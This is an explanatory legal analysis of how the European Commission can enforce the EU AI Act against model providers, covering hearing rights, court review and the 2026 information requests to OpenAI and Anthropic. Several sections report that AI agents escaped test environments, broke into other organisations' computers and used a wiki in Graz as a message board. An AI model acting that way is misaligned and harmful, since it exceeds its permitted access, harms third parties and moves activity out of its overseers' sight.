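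Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. It also gives them access to their file, subject to confidentiality, and requires the institution to give reasons for its decisions. These rights are not limited to fines, and they bind the Commission even if an implementing regulation does not mention them.

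The Court of Justice has applied such guarantees strictly to technical decisions. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty. The Commission, relying on a group of experts, refused because it considered a European microscope equivalent. The Court found the decision invalid, partly because the university had been unable to explain its position to the group and the group lacked the necessary expertise. The Court added that procedural guarantees are even more important when an authority has wide discretion over a complex technical question. That reasoning applies well to the evaluation of an AI model.

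The law is less clear on how much evidence a provider may see before a request. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about frozen assets, the Court held that an EU authority must disclose the evidence it relies on against a person, unless security or similar interests prevent this. On that reasoning, the provider should receive the evaluation report and enough test data to check its main conclusions. The provider could not necessarily demand the whole file, including documents the Commission does not rely on, even if they might help its defence.

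EU courts generally annul a measure for lack of a hearing only if a hearing might have changed the result. The Charter protects a provider against a withdrawal based on evidence it has never seen, but the provider may have to go to court to learn how much evidence it was entitled to. The Commission could avoid most of these disputes by sending the provider the evaluation report with a draft of the request.

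### Review by the EU courts

The EU courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act (Recital 169, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A company has two months and ten days from notification to ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul a decision. It can then appeal the General Court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The General Court examines whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure, and got the facts and the law right. It leaves the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusion. Judges would not decide which of two classifiers blocks more attack code, but they could annul a request to withdraw a model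 if the evaluators had tested it only with its safeguards off and the Commission had ignored this. They could not order the provider to use a classifier instead, so the Commission would have to decide again.

Challenging the decision in court does not suspend it. The provider must apply for suspension separately and show that its case has some merit, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the opposing interests. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the provider's survival.

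These conditions are demanding. In a case about the Digital Services Act, Amazon asked the General Court to suspend its duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site, and the court's president agreed in 2023. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law. A company would find it similarly hard to persuade a court to suspend an order to withdraw a model that helps criminals. It would have a better chance if the Commission had ordered it to withdraw a harmless model over missing paperwork.

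Access to a model raises a different problem, because a company cannot take back what evaluators have seen. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners argued the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. AI & Partners relied on Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court. But in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted competition inspections without a judge's prior permission because the courts could fully review them afterwards. The Commission can make the same argument about access to models.

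Court review after the fact protects model weights less well than office documents. A court can forbid the Commission to use evidence it obtained unlawfully, but it cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights. The provider may also lack proof of what the evaluators did. BSA objected that a provider cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose if logging is switched off. A record kept by the Commission and open to the judges would partly solve this.

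The courts have more power over fines. Article 101(5) gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the Court of First Instance raised BASF's fine for a cartel in an animal-feed additive from €34.97 million to €35.02 million. While a case is pending, a company can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying.

### Safeguards and urgent risks

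Longer deadlines for providers could make it harder for the Commission to act as quickly as Uuk wants. How much harder depends on which deadline is extended.

Giving providers more time to answer preliminary findings would do little damage. A fine does not itself stop a danger, and the Commission can request measures in the meantime. CCIA Europe proposed four weeks instead of 21 days, which would delay a fine by one week at the end of an investigation that might last a year or more.

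Giving the provider full access to the file before every request would take much longer. The Commission would have to remove secrets from each document and settle disputes with the firms that supplied them, while the model stayed on the market. Disclosing only the evidence behind the request would be faster and would give the provider most of what it needs to answer. In an emergency, the Commission can disclose even that evidence after the measure, since Article 18 already provides for a hearing afterwards.

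Uuk was also concerned that the rules protect providers and leave the public uninformed. He wanted the Commission to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation, and to let researchers, civil society groups and affected downstream firms submit evidence during proceedings, as third parties can in competition cases. The July text contains neither proposal. Downstream firms can comment only if they are complainants, and only when the Commission is about to close a case.

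The rights in Article 94 belong only to the provider. If the Commission proposes to withdraw the model behind a bank's scoring system, it has no express duty to hear the bank, and the bank would struggle to challenge a request addressed to another company. The bank would have to persuade the provider to pass on its concerns within the 10 working days the provider has to respond.

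## The first use of the powers in 2026

By 4 December 2026, four months after its powers began, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them, the information request. It wrote first to a wide group of model providers, and later to OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests of AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks by themselves. During these tests, agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such tests.

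### The August requests

The Commission sent its first requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has probably seen the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had already used its new powers that week, so Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right.

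Some of the letters concerned safety and security. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitor how a model is used after release. The copyright letters went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

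The Commission did not write to every provider. Virkkunen explained that it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. She did not name the companies that received a letter.

### What a "simple request" means for a model provider

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 obliges model providers to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not. The title might lead a provider to think a reply is optional, because operators of AI systems do not have to answer simple requests, but Article 91 has no such category. Before the powers began, Virkkunen said that requests for information would "become mandatory", Pisonero Hernández reported.

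The Commission may have borrowed the term "simple request" from competition law, which also distinguishes simple requests from requests by decision. Under competition law, a company that ignores a simple request faces no fine until the Commission has adopted a decision demanding the information. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not reply, and the company then risks a fine. Article 101 does not require a second request, but the Commission may still prefer to send one because a company that has ignored two requests would struggle to deny that it was negligent.

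The text of a letter matters more than its title. Every request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, and Article 91 is the natural basis for questions about training summaries and Article 55 because they concern models. If a letter still said that the provider was free not to answer, the provider would have a good defence against a fine for silence, but the title alone would be a poor excuse. A false answer is risky in any case, since even an operator that replies voluntarily must tell the truth.

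### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that more than 700 agents, running on two OpenAI models, were involved. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, a mistake at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had connected Claude to the internet instead of a simulation.

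Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public, and that the Commission might "follow up more formally", The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

More cases emerged in September. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 7 September, the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September, researchers described an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

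The same day, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said that the Commission could evaluate models and demand mitigation, and "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall them. He was restating what Article 93 allows, and did not announce that the Commission would request any of these measures.

By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. These tests could give the AI Office a reason to start its own evaluation. But ENISA's results cannot by themselves support a request for mitigation unless the Commission appoints the agency under Article 92.

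### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their first formal request in early October, but the date is not certain. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the recipients of that month's letters included some developers of the most advanced models. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, writes that the August letters went mainly to firms that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, which would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October the Swiss news agency AWP named both companies as recipients, and Bloomberg also reports that the Commission approached them in October. Euronews, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both had first handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found these insufficient.

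Also on 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. She suggested to AWP that companies' warnings about their own technology might be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

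The second request is easier to date because Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the AI Office had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents. Bloomberg's sources place the questions about the break-ins in October, but Virkkunen, whose account is first-hand, described the earlier request as a general one about testing and monitoring. According to ECO, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved.

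Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. This is consistent with what officials said in July, which concerned only the first two disclosures. She added that other companies had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, even honest answers to the November questions may be incomplete.

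KultureGeek dates the replies to 24 November. The companies had already answered the general request when Virkkunen spoke in Lisbon, so the date must refer to the questions about the incidents, which they took 18 days to answer.

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

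Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as investigating the two companies since October. That is fair in the everyday sense of "investigating", but an information request does not open formal proceedings, which the Future of Life Institute says may end in a fine. If Bloomberg's report is accurate, the Commission is therefore considering a fine.

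### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude the Commission cannot act on the break-ins. A Commission official believes the Act can apply when the effects reach the EU market. Bloomberg's sources gave a different reason the Act might apply, which is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

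The Act has a second, narrower exclusion for AI used exclusively for scientific research and development, which Cybersecurity360's *EU AI Act* also lists. This exclusion is of little use to a company that tests a model in order to sell it.

Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so whether a test is exempt may depend on the model. Suppose the chatbot company in the earlier examples runs a security test on the model behind its chatbot, and the model's agents escape the test environment and enter a clinic's network in Vienna. Even though the test was internal, the exemption does not apply because the model is already on the market.

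The company might say that it was testing a new version not yet available outside the company. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further work on a model after the main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that view, a retrained version of a released model does not get its own exemption, but a model trained from scratch does. This may be one reason the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic which models were involved.

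For an entirely new model, the company has a strong argument that Article 55 does not yet apply, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But the Act is not quite consistent on this point. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise before training ends, so lawmakers evidently expected at least one duty to begin before release.

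Article 2(8) also contains an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." This helps the Commission less than it first seems to, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. Although the clinic's network is real, agents that escape from a simulation are not taking part in such a trial. Anthropic's case comes closer because Claude had access to the real internet, but nobody had meant to give it that access.

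### Effects on the EU market

The official's argument has little support in the Act's text. A foreign provider of an AI system falls under the Act if people use the system's output in the EU, but the corresponding rule for models covers providers that place a model on the EU market. The definition of systemic risk mentions a significant impact on that market, but it describes the risks a provider must control and does not specify when the duty begins.

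In *Intel* (2017), a competition case, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission can act against conduct outside the EU if that conduct foreseeably has immediate and substantial effects inside the EU. By analogy, the Commission could answer a company that objected that its test took place in California, but not one that objected that the Act excludes such tests wherever they take place.

The Commission also considers a model that a company uses only internally to be on the market if that use affects the rights of people in the EU. If the agents had copied patients' records from the clinic, the Commission could argue that this condition was met. The company would reply that it was testing the model, not using it, and that an accident cannot place a product on the market. This is a good reply, because otherwise a company would lose the exemption for testing whenever a test went wrong.

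It is also unclear how many of the known incidents affected the EU. The wiki in Graz is the clearest case of one that did. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes Hugging Face as an American platform, although European firms also use it.

### The duty to assess risks from development

Bloomberg's sources have the better theory, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 also refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission counts both loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that providers must address.

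The exemption and this duty can be reconciled. While a model is unreleased, the Act does not apply to its testing. Once the provider releases it, the provider must be able to show that it also assessed the risks of the model's development. If the company's agents entered the clinic's network in June and the company released the model in September, its risk assessment would have to cover the break-in. The Commission would be judging the assessment of a model on the market, and could treat the June test as evidence. This reading gives both provisions a purpose, but it does not help the Commission if the company never releases the model in the EU.

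Virkkunen went further on 1 December. According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), she said that providers may not continue to develop, market or use their models if the systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its powers. Article 55 contains no such explicit ban. The code of practice commits its signatories to a similar restriction, and Soares lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them. But the code is voluntary, so a company that broke this commitment would mainly lose a convenient way of showing that it complied with the Act. The Commission would still have to prove that the company had infringed it.

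### Late reports and earlier conduct

Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice generally gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Act defines a serious incident fairly narrowly, as a malfunction that leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. Leaving messages on a wiki may not count as a serious incident, but copying patients' records probably would if agents did it.

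Cornelißen cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident. If OpenAI also waited that long to tell the AI Office, and the incident was serious enough to require a report, it missed the code's deadline. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived, so there is no proof that it was late. The report also does not show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's view of the exemption, since a careful company may report an incident without believing it has to.

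The timing of the incidents could also make it harder for the Commission to impose a fine. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the article on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026. The attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened before that date. Article 49 of the EU Charter forbids retroactive penalties, and the EU courts apply the same principle to competition fines, so the companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that ended before the article on fines applied.

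The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued or began later, such as a risk assessment that was still inadequate in September, a late incident report or a misleading answer in November.

### What the Commission could request

Which measures are available depends on the status of each model involved:

| Model involved in the incident | If the Act covers development before release | If it does not |
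|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | All powers | All powers |
| Released in the EU after the incident | All powers, including over the testing itself | All powers over the released model and its risk assessment |
| Never released in the EU | Information, evaluation and mitigation; nothing to withdraw | Probably only questions to establish whether the exemption applies |

If the Commission is right, the most useful measures would concern how a company tests its models. The Commission could ask for stricter isolation of test environments, limits on what agents can reach, and staff who watch long tests and can stop them. Because these measures come under Article 55, it would probably have to evaluate the model first. The evaluators would also need to examine more than the model. In Anthropic's case, the fault was partly in the set-up of the test, which experts would not find by sending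 questions to Claude. They might find it with access to the company's hosting infrastructure, which the Implementing Regulation allows.

Withdrawing the model from the market would be a poor remedy for these incidents, because customers would lose it while the company continued the internal tests in which the break-ins occurred. Withdrawal would make sense only if an evaluation showed that the released model behaves the same way for customers. Even then, the Commission would have to explain why switching off the functions that let the model act on other computers was not enough.

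The AI Office has stronger powers over operators of AI systems, including inspections and daily penalties, and Virkkunen has said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). These powers add little in this case because Article 2(8) exempts both systems and models before release, and the Act's duties for systems that are not high-risk mostly concern transparency, such as telling users they are dealing with AI.

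If the Commission is wrong, it can still pursue the questions it sent in August, because they concern models on the market. It can also ask when each model was released, because it needs the date to tell whether the exemption applies. A break-in by an unreleased model might give it reason to evaluate a released model with similar abilities from the same company. In each case, the company would risk a fine if it gave false answers or refused access.

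Other laws would deal with the break-ins themselves. Article 2(8) requires exempt testing to comply with the rest of EU law, including data protection law. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to treat unauthorised access to computer systems as a crime, but only when it is intentional, and intent is hard to prove when no person planned the attack. The clinic in Vienna could sue the company for damages. None of these laws would let the Commission ask the company to change how it tests its next model.

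### Reactions in the United States

President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further. In July, after the Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act but before it made its first request under the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported.

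The incidents have also worried American officials and politicians. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were investigating them. According to Soares, members of Congress had proposed a "kill switch", which would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models if severe risks arose. These American concerns make it harder to portray the Commission's questions as an attack on American business, although the US government may still object to a European authority fining the companies for tests they ran in the United States.

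The Commission is under pressure to act faster. DIGITAL SME, the association of smaller technology firms, complained in July that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in had been "silence". In a letter, researchers and civil-society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six months end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would still fall within that period.
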